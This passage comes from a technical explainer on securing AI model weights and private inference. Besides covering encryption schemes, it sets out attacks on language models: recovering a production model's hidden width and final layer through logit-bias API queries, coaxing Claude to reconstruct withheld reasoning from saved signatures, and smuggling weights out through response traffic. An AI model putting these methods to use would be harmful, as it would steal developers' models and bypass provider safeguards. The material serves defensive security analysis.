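
None of the four operations hides a column's direction. Rescaling turns the column (3, 4) into (6, 8), which points the same way, and shuffling only changes the column's position. Changing a few entries out of hundreds barely changes its direction. The matrix *L* can disturb only a few dimensions.

Zhou and colleagues' attack assumes that the private model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, which is common for small models. If a scheme changes its disguise regularly, the attacker can remove *L* by comparing several versions of the same matrix. The attacker then matches each column with the most similar column of the public model and corrects the remaining errors by training on at most 1% of the original amount of task data.

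| What the attacker starts with | Average accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| The private weights, undisguised | 91.1% |
| Disguised weights, with the attack | about 90% |
| The public model only | 62.5% |
| Disguised weights, used as they are | about 40% |

The disguises stop a thief who only copies the file, since training from the disguised weights works worse than starting from the public model, but they don't stop someone who knows which public model to compare the weights with. The experiments covered classification tasks and models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. The last stage of the attack needs a related public model, so the result does not carry over directly to a model that a company trained from scratch and kept private.

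The team's remedy, which also mixes rows and columns with one another, reduced the attacker's accuracy to 62.2%. They tested it only against the existing attack, not one adapted to it, and do not claim that it is secure in general. Earlier designers of these schemes mostly showed that a few obvious ways of undoing the disguise failed, which is much weaker evidence of security than a reduction to a hard problem.

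### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption has a security proof by reduction and doesn't need a trusted execution environment (TEE). The customer encrypts the prompt, the server computes on the ciphertext, and the customer decrypts the answer. Like ML-KEM, it uses small errors to hide a secret.

In a toy version, the customer's secret key is *s* = 123 and all arithmetic is modulo 10,007. To encrypt 3, the customer multiplies it by 100, picks a random number (45) and a small error (2), and sends the pair (45, 123 × 45 + 300 + 2), which is (45, 5837). To decrypt, the customer subtracts 123 × 45 from 5837 to get 302, rounds to the nearest hundred, and divides by 100 to recover 3. In the same way, the pair (31, 4212) encrypts 4 with an error of −1.

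The server can add these pairs entry by entry without knowing *s*. The sum, (76, 42), decrypts to 701, or 7 after rounding. The server can also multiply the first pair by a weight of 5. The result, (225, 9171), decrypts to 1510, or 15 after rounding. The error has grown from 2 to 10, and once it exceeds 50, rounding gives the wrong answer.

These two operations are enough to multiply an encrypted vector by a matrix of known weights. Attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, also requires multiplying encrypted numbers by each other. The server can do this with an extra public key from the customer, but the errors grow faster.

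Systems for language models mostly use a scheme called CKKS, which packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext and accepts small errors in the results. A ciphertext has a limited number of levels, and each multiplication uses one. When none are left, the server must refresh the ciphertext by bootstrapping, which runs a version of the decryption procedure while everything stays encrypted, using an encrypted copy of the customer's secret key. In Kanpak and Unat's *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026), a ciphertext has 13 usable levels between refreshes, and each refresh takes 368 milliseconds on an H100.

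The security of CKKS depends on the hardness of ring learning with errors, a lattice problem closely related to the one behind ML-KEM. The toy version is easy to break, but a typical real ciphertext uses polynomials with 65,536 coefficients. Bootstrapping also requires the assumption that it is safe to publish a key encrypted under itself.

Homomorphic encryption lets anyone turn an encryption of 3 into an encryption of 15, so by design it does not meet the formal definition of integrity that AES-GCM meets. The published systems therefore assume that the server follows the protocol but may try to learn the private data. A malicious server could run a different model or return an encryption of nonsense.

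### Replacing functions with polynomials

CKKS can add and multiply, but a language model also uses exponentials, divisions and square roots. The server has to replace each of these with a polynomial that is accurate over a chosen range. For example, 1 + *x* + *x*²/2 is a fair approximation of e*ˣ* near zero, but at *x* = −10 it gives 41, while the true value is about 0.00005.

A wider range needs a polynomial of higher degree, which uses more levels. This is a problem for language models, which produce a few values far larger than the rest. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, adopt two remedies from earlier work. One puts fixed public tokens at the start of the prompt so that the most extreme values occur at those tokens. The other rotates the model's internal coordinates so that a large value in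 one coordinate is spread across many. Fan and colleagues choose the ranges by running sample texts and adding a safety margin, but no sample can guarantee that every future prompt will stay within them.

Approximation can also change the answer. Kanpak and Unat compared encrypted inference with the ordinary model step by step and found that the two sometimes selected different tokens.

### When a decrypted result reveals the key

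In 2021, Li and Micciancio showed that CKKS can leak its secret key when the customer shares decrypted results. In the toy example above, an exact scheme would round 701 to 7 and discard the error, but an approximate scheme treats the error as part of the answer and returns 7.01. Somebody who has the ciphertext (76, 42) and learns this result can calculate 42 − 701, which is 9348 modulo 10,007, and divide by 76 to get the secret key, 123.

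The original security proof for CKKS was correct, but it assumed an adversary who never sees decrypted results. This assumption makes little difference for an exact scheme, because the adversary could already compute the result from the messages. In an approximate scheme such as CKKS, however, the decrypted result also contains the error that was supposed to hide the key.

In Kanpak and Unat's system, the attack does not apply because the customer decrypts only the final output and sends nothing decrypted back. It would apply if a hospital had a provider compute a risk score under encryption and then sent the raw decrypted score back to that provider. The usual defence is to add enough fresh noise to a result before sharing it to hide the original error, which makes the result somewhat less precise.

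### What homomorphic inference costs

*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) reports processing an encrypted 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B in 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. On eight RTX PRO 6000 cards, it took 21.6 seconds, slightly more than the 20 seconds reported for Sylph, an earlier system built specifically for multiple GPUs. In September, Fan and colleagues reported 366.4 seconds on one H100 for a prompt of the same length, using a different method. Without encryption, an H100 can read the model's 16 GB of weights from memory in about 5 milliseconds, and the arithmetic for 128 tokens takes a similar time, which suggests that encryption makes processing the prompt about ten thousand times slower.

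Those times cover only processing the prompt. Generating an answer is harder, because the server must feed each new token back into the model without learning which one it was. Earlier systems sent encrypted scores to the customer, who decrypted them, picked a token and returned it encrypted. With GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters, the customer had to stay online for 4.72 hours to get 16 tokens.

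In Kanpak and Unat's system, the server selects each output token under encryption, so the customer can disconnect after sending the prompt. On one H100, GPT-2 small takes 4,630 seconds to process the prompt and 544 seconds for each further token, so a 100-token answer takes more than 16 hours. Each token needs 1,072 refreshes, which take up nearly three quarters of the time. For Llama-3-8B with a context of 32 tokens, Kanpak and Unat project 0.44 hours of refreshing per token. Saini and colleagues' unprotected copy of the model produced 240 tokens a second on an A100.

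In some designs, matrix multiplication takes longer than refreshing. *MOAI* (2026) reports that for one layer of LLaMA-3-8B with a one-token input, three large matrix multiplications take about 18 GPU-seconds and refreshing takes just over 3.

Ciphertexts are also large. With the settings in *Cachemir* (2026), a ciphertext with all its levels is about 29 MB and holds 32,768 numbers, which would fit into 64 KB unencrypted. A 128-token prompt for Llama-3-8B fills 16 ciphertexts, or about 460 MB. The customer can send less data by encrypting at a lower level, and sends the prompt only once.

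In all these systems, the server has the weights in plaintext. Homomorphic encryption therefore protects the customer's prompt from the provider, but it doesn't protect a developer's secret weights on a rented machine. The weights could in principle be encrypted too, but every multiplication by a weight would then involve two ciphertexts, which is considerably slower.

### Splitting numbers between parties

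Secure multi-party computation can hide the prompt and the weights from the machines that process them. In its simplest form, the owner of a number splits it into two shares and gives one to each of two servers. For example, 7 could be split into 60 and 48, which add up to 7 modulo 101, and 5 could be split into 90 and 16. Each share alone is uniformly random, so neither server can learn the number from its own share.

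To add 7 and 5, each server adds its own shares. Server A gets 49 and server B gets 64, which add up to 12 modulo 101. The servers don't have to communicate.

Multiplication needs some help prepared in advance, namely shares of two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and of their product, *c*. Let *a* = 20, *b* = 33 and *c* = 54:

| | Number | Server A's share | Server B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 7 | 60 | 48 |
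| *y* | 5 | 90 | 16 |
| *a* | 20 | 50 | 71 |
| *b* | 33 | 10 | 23 |
| *c* | 54 | 80 | 75 |

1. Each server subtracts its share of *a* from its share of *x*, and its share of *b* from its share of *y*. They exchange the results and learn *d* = *x* − *a* = 88 and *e* = *y* − *b* = 73.
2. Each server computes its share of *c* + *db* + *ea*. Server A also adds *de*.
3. Server A now has 25 and server B has 10. Together they make 35, which is 7 × 5.

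The servers learn *d* and *e*, but neither server knows *a* or *b*. These are random values that act as one-time pads, so the servers must never use them twice.

Anyone who gets both shares can add them to recover the secret, so the method protects nothing if the two servers collude. It provides little protection if one cloud company owns both servers or one stolen password opens both. The customer and the provider can instead act as the two parties, as in *SecMoE* (2026), where the customer holds the prompt and the provider holds the weights. Neither has a reason to give its secret to the other. The customer's computer must then stay connected and take part in the whole calculation, and both sides must still follow the protocol.

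Every multiplication of secret values requires an exchange of messages, and functions such as the exponential take many rounds. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites overheads of hundreds of seconds per token for cryptographic methods in general, including this one. Fan and colleagues name the volume of traffic and the need to stay online as the main burdens of multi-party systems.

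Newer designs reduce this overhead. *SecMoE*, which handles models that activate only some of their parts for each token, cuts traffic by a factor of 1.8 to 29.8 compared with two earlier systems. *FuseFSS* (2026) moves much of the work into a preparation phase before the prompt arrives, but each inference uses up a set of keys that somebody has to generate, store and deliver.

| Method | Prompt hidden from | Weights hidden from | Reported time |
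|---|---|---|---|
| Masking with noise (Batan Arachchige and colleagues) | owner of the GPU | customer only | about half that of a full TDX run, 3–4 billion parameters |
| Shuffled weights with reused masks (Saini and colleagues) | nobody | device owner, until the attack | 3.61 s to the first token, LLaMA-3 8B, A100 |
| Homomorphic encryption (You and colleagues) | server | customer only | 94.5 s for a 128-token prompt, Llama-3-8B, one H100 |
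| Homomorphic encryption (Kanpak and Unat) | server | customer only | 544 s per generated token, GPT-2 small, one H100 |
| Multi-party computation (cited by Duddu and He) | the other parties | the other parties | hundreds of seconds per token, a figure for cryptographic methods in general |

None of the purely cryptographic methods can run a commercial-size model at close to conversational speed. They are better suited to small models and single decisions, such as classifying one medical record overnight.

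### Proving which model ran

A provider could also charge for a large model and secretly run a cheaper one. A zero-knowledge proof of inference is meant to expose this. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, it sends a proof that the answer came from the committed weights and the customer's prompt. The weights stay hidden from the customer, but the provider sees the prompt. The proof also does not show that the committed model is good.

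These proofs work because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Suppose a machine returns *C* as the product of two large matrices, *A* and *B*. The verifier picks a random vector *r* and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes three matrix-vector multiplications instead of a full matrix multiplication. Modulo a large prime *p*, a wrong *C* passes with probability at most 1/*p*. Slalom uses this test to check its GPU's results.

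The machine must not have access to *r* before it commits to *C*. If it had access to *r* = (1, 2) in advance, it could add the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (0, 0) to the correct product. That matrix times *r* is zero, so the incorrect product would pass the test.

Proving a whole inference in zero knowledge has been slow. zkLLM (2024) needed up to 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. Other kinds of check take far less time. *TensorCommitments* (2026) adds 0.97% to the provider's time and 0.12% for the verifier when LLaMA2-13B generates 512 tokens on an A100. With *Maverick* (2026), a laptop or desktop sends the matrix multiplications to a remote machine and checks the results. When the customer wants verification without privacy, it generates 7 to 33 tokens a second with a 400-billion-parameter version of Llama 4, depending on the computer.

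Many zero-knowledge proofs rely on random challenges from a verifier. Waiting for these is inconvenient, so developers normally use the Fiat-Shamir method, in which the prover computes each challenge by hashing everything it has committed to so far. The security proofs for this method usually treat the hash function as a perfectly random function that programs can only query from outside, whereas a real hash function is a short program that another program can contain.

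In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov turned this difference into a practical attack on a standard type of proof. They designed a program that computes the hash function itself and can therefore predict the challenge, which let them produce valid-looking proofs of false results. The attack does not depend on a weakness in the hash function, because an attacker can build a suitable program for whichever function the system uses.

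An ordinary language model does not compute its proof system's hash function, so the attack does not forge a proof for a model whose architecture the customer knows. The attack is a danger when the prover also chooses the program. A customer should therefore check both that a proof is valid and which calculation it refers to.

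## What leaves through permitted access

At best, the protections described so far would make a real service equivalent to an ideal one, which takes a prompt, returns the answer and reveals nothing else to anyone. But even the ideal service's answers depend on the weights, so a customer who asks enough questions learns something about the weights without breaking a cipher or violating any assumption of a proof.

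### Measuring a model from its scores

A language model scores every token in its vocabulary before it picks one. The last layer computes the scores by multiplying the hidden state, a list of *h* numbers, by a matrix *W* with one row per token. The hidden width *h* is much smaller than the vocabulary. In the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, *h* was 8,192 and the vocabulary had 32,000 tokens. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this difference to recover part of a commercial model through its API in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024).

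Suppose the hidden width is 2 and there are four tokens, whose rows in *W* are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (1, 1) and D = (2, −1). Three prompts might give these scores:

| Prompt | Hidden state (secret) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The attacker sees only the scores. Each set of four scores could vary in four independent ways, but the third set is exactly twice the first plus the second. The scores for any further prompt will also be a combination of the first two sets, because any hidden state is a combination of (1, 2) and (3, 1). The attacker concludes that the hidden width is 2.

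Real scores contain rounding errors, so the match is never exact. Carlini and colleagues collected more answers than the model had hidden dimensions and measured how strongly the answers varied in each independent direction. The variation drops sharply after the first *h* directions. On five of six public models, this gave the width to within one. On the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they measured 757 instead of 768 and found that the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

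The same scores also expose the last layer. Reading the first two rows of the table downwards gives a pair of numbers for each token: A = (1, 3), B = (2, 1), C = (3, 4) and D = (0, 5). These are the rows of *W* multiplied by an unknown 2 × 2 matrix made from the two hidden states. The multiplication preserves linear relationships between tokens, so C is still the sum of A and B. The attacker can't undo the multiplication from the scores alone, because many versions of *W* produce the same scores. Multiplying *W* by any invertible matrix and the hidden states by its inverse leaves every score unchanged.

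### What the attack cost and how providers responded

No commercial service that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned all the scores. OpenAI's API gave the logarithms of the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens. It also let customers add a "logit bias" to the scores of chosen tokens, for example to discourage a word. An attacker could use the bias to push any four tokens into the top five, alongside the token that normally ranks first. If a token with a bias of 20 scores 15 above the usual top token, its unbiased score is 5 below. The attacker repeats this with the next four tokens until they have enough scores.

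With OpenAI's permission, the team tried this on five of its models:

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths and asked the team not to publish the last two.

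OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues suggested forbidding customers from using the bias and seeing probabilities in the same request, which makes the attack about ten times more expensive. The attack still works, because an attacker can raise a token's bias until the model picks that token, and the bias needed shows how far its score was below the top score. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per score. Removing the bias would stop every attack in the paper, but some customers use it to control what the model writes.

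The stolen layer is a small part of a model, with about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total, in the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it and no obvious way to reach the layers behind it. Their most precise method recovered about 23 bits per score. Even if every bit gave new information about the reference weight file, an attacker would need about 350 billion scores to copy all 8 × 10¹² bits of it.

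### Exact extraction of small networks

Researchers have recovered whole networks, but only small ones of a simple type. Most of this work concerns ReLU networks, in which each unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The network's output is therefore made up of straight lines, with a kink wherever a unit switches on. For example, the output of a network that computes 3 × max(0, 2*x* − 4) is flat until *x* = 2 and then rises with a slope of 6. An attacker who finds the kink and measures the slope on both sides can build an equivalent network, such as 6 × max(0, *x* − 2). In a larger network, the attacker can find the direction of one unit's weights from the change in slope at a kink, but must then work out on which side the unit is active.

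The largest extraction mentioned in the background to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) is of a ReLU network with 1.2 million parameters. The reference model is more than 800,000 times larger. The paper itself attacks GLU blocks, a component of many current language models, but only in isolation, and a customer of a language model can't query one block on its own.

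Other work has reduced the information an attacker needs. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) covers networks that reveal only their highest few probabilities. In September, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) used only the label the network chose. The attack worked on image classifiers with four or six hidden layers of 16 units each. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 test inputs, but those inputs were random numbers rather than pictures. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) drops the usual requirement that the attacker know the network's layout.

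Deeper layers remain difficult to recover even when an attacker has more access than a customer. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) gave their attack internal values that no customer would have. On their largest artificial network, the attack recovered no units of the deepest hidden layer when the network used ordinary ReLU, and 51 to 57 when it used Leaky ReLU, a variant that never goes completely flat.

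Carlini and colleagues give several reasons these methods don't carry over to commercial language models. Finding a kink requires tiny changes to the input, but a prompt can only be changed by whole tokens. The models also use smoother activation functions than ReLU, contain parts such as attention that the attacks can't handle, and output scores with limited precision.

### Distillation

A competitor may not need the original weights. In distillation, a developer collects answers from a strong model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to produce similar ones. The student's weights may differ from the teacher's in number and arrangement. Biswas and colleagues explain why two models can make the same predictions with different parameters.

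Stealing the reference weight file would give the thief the complete model, ready to run. A developer who distills the model instead needs a base model and the computing power to train it, and the student model learns mainly what the collected answers cover. But the developer needs only an account to collect those answers.

Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is over distilling somebody else's model against its terms of use. Anthropic, which doesn't offer its Claude models in China, made the most detailed accusations in 2026, first in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, and then in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September. An exchange here is one request and its answer:

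| Company accused | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | none | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | none | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

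In between, Anthropic told two US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts to hold 28.8 million exchanges with Claude from 22 April to 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. That period overlaps the one in the table, so the two figures shouldn't be added together.

The companies mostly reached Claude through resellers that open accounts under false names. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Some collectors also bought transcripts. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought conversations that intermediaries had logged.

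### Recovering hidden reasoning

The most valuable material was Claude's reasoning, the text it writes while working towards an answer, because a student model trained on it can learn the method as well as the result. Anthropic's API withholds the full reasoning and instead returns a "thinking signature", a reference the service uses to find the reasoning again when the conversation continues.

Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek got round this by saving the signature, opening a new session and getting Claude to turn the signature back into the full text. Like the relay attacks on attestation, this works because the service accepts something genuine outside its original session. Claude Fable 5.1 partly remedies this by stopping new API accounts from changing the instructions, tools or messages that come before the reasoning.

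Anthropic also says that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and passed off Claude's answers as those of its Kimi model. Some requests contained live passwords and surveillance footage. TLS would not have revealed this to the customers, because their connections ended at Moonshot's genuine server.

### How strong the accusations are

These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies, and outsiders can't check them without its logs. Anthropic says it identified the companies in February from network addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, confirmation by other firms. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek in a letter to a congressional committee that month. It also notes that US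 developers are themselves accused of training on other people's work without permission.

On 8 September, the FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA jointly accused Chinese developers in an advisory of distilling American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai as the companies named. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) adds MiniMax and StepFun.

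Moonshot declined to comment on the September report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment on the June accusation when the Chinese newspaper Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the US claims groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures.

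A count of exchanges also doesn't show how much they contributed to a finished model. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that US officials were accusing Moonshot in July of using distillation to build Kimi K3, and that researchers objected that nobody had produced evidence. Anthropic's September report gives far more detail about how Moonshot allegedly collected answers, but not about which Kimi models it trained on them. The evidence for large-scale collection is fairly strong, since the agencies, OpenAI and Anthropic all report it, but the evidence that it explains the quality of the Chinese models is much weaker.

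Anthropic's countermeasures include classifiers for detecting patterns of extraction, identity checks for suspicious accounts, and summaries in place of full reasoning. As with the logit bias, honest customers are also affected, since they learn less from a summary about how the model reached its answer. No measure of this kind can remove the problem entirely, because an answer that is useful to a customer is usually also useful as training data.

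### Limits on outgoing data

Model weights are very large files, so defenders can slow their theft by limiting outbound bandwidth. The reference weight file takes about 2.2 hours to leave a data centre at 1 Gbit/s, and 9.3 days at 10 Mbit/s. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced that it had installed "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the systems that hold weights and can block unusual traffic. It expects to lower the limits until even a thief who had taken over much of the network would struggle to finish before somebody noticed. The announcement gives no rates.

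Such a limit works only if it covers every exit, including backups, transfers to other data centres, engineers' laptops and drives carried out by hand. The hardest exit to restrict is the stream of answers to customers, because the company earns its money from it. Ten thousand customers who each receive a padded stream of 100 kbit/s use 1 Gbit/s in total. An intruder who controls the software that sends the answers could hide pieces of the weights in replies to their own accounts. Using 1% of that traffic, they would have the whole file in 9.3 days, and a meter that measures only the total would show nothing unusual. Padding against traffic analysis makes this easier, because the operator already expects meaningless bytes in every message.

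Somebody must also act on the alarm. At 10 Mbit/s, a security team that takes a full day to respond has lost 108 GB, about 11% of the file, which is not a working model. At 1 Gbit/s, a day is long enough to copy the whole file several times. In one attack that Anthropic describes, on an enterprise software company, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters group went from first access to bulk theft within hours. In another case, they took more than a terabyte from a technology provider. Neither theft is described as involving model weights, but the second was at least as large as the reference file.

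A thief can halve the amount of data to move by rounding each weight from eight bits to four, with some loss of quality. The owner should meter the encrypted file as strictly as the unencrypted weights, since a thief who already has the encrypted file needs only the data key.

Distillation is hard to notice in a service's traffic. At 10 KB per exchange, the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba total about 1.5 TB, more than the reference file. Over three months, that averages only 1.5 Mbit/s, and all of it is prompts and answers that the service is meant to carry.

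### How weights have leaked

In the two best-known leaks, people with permission to hold the weights passed them on. In early 2023, Meta gave LLaMA to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later somebody posted the weights for anyone to download. In January 2024, a compressed version of a Mistral model appeared online. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

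Neither leak required anyone to break a cipher or steal a password, because Meta and Mistral had intended the recipients to be able to read the weights. Stronger encryption would not have prevented either leak, but a customer that could run the model only inside an attested machine, without holding the data key, would have had much less to leak.

Stolen credentials are a more likely route for an outsider. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the attackers used a single stolen developer token to take full control of a company's cloud environment in about three hours. Attackers with that much control over an AI company's cloud might be able to approve their own request for a weight key. Two-party authorisation, in which a second person must approve access to the weights, is meant to prevent this. Anthropic lists it among its more than 100 security controls, along with a rule that employees' computers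 run only approved programs.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report on weights sorts defences by the strongest attacker they are likely to stop:

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs |
| SL2 | professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | those agencies' top-priority operations |

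The strength of the cipher hardly changes from one level to the next, because even a state can't search through 2²⁵⁶ keys. The levels differ in the other ways an attacker might get the key or the decrypted weights, such as guessing a password, bribing an engineer or attaching a probe to the memory. Cryptographic hardware matters most at SL4 and SL5, which call for TEEs with physical protection that current server processors don't provide on their own.

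Outsiders have little information for placing a company on this scale. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, offers only a personal estimate and says that the information is not public. Anthropic has assessed itself, but on its own scale. It says ASL-3, the standard it adopted for Claude Opus 4, is suitable against sophisticated non-state attackers. That claim overlaps with much of SL3 and does not cover a state agency that specifically targets the company.

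The requirements for reaching the top level are also unsettled. In 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* set out a first version, for defending against attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything publicly known. In an essay for the policy institute IFP, members of the team behind the RAND report propose a national effort to reach that level.

A laboratory that protects its weights at SL5 could still leak the knowledge of how to make them. A later RAND report defines five similar levels for algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how behind AI progress. A company can keep its weights encrypted on a few guarded systems, but its insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and the memories of its staff, whom a competitor can hire.
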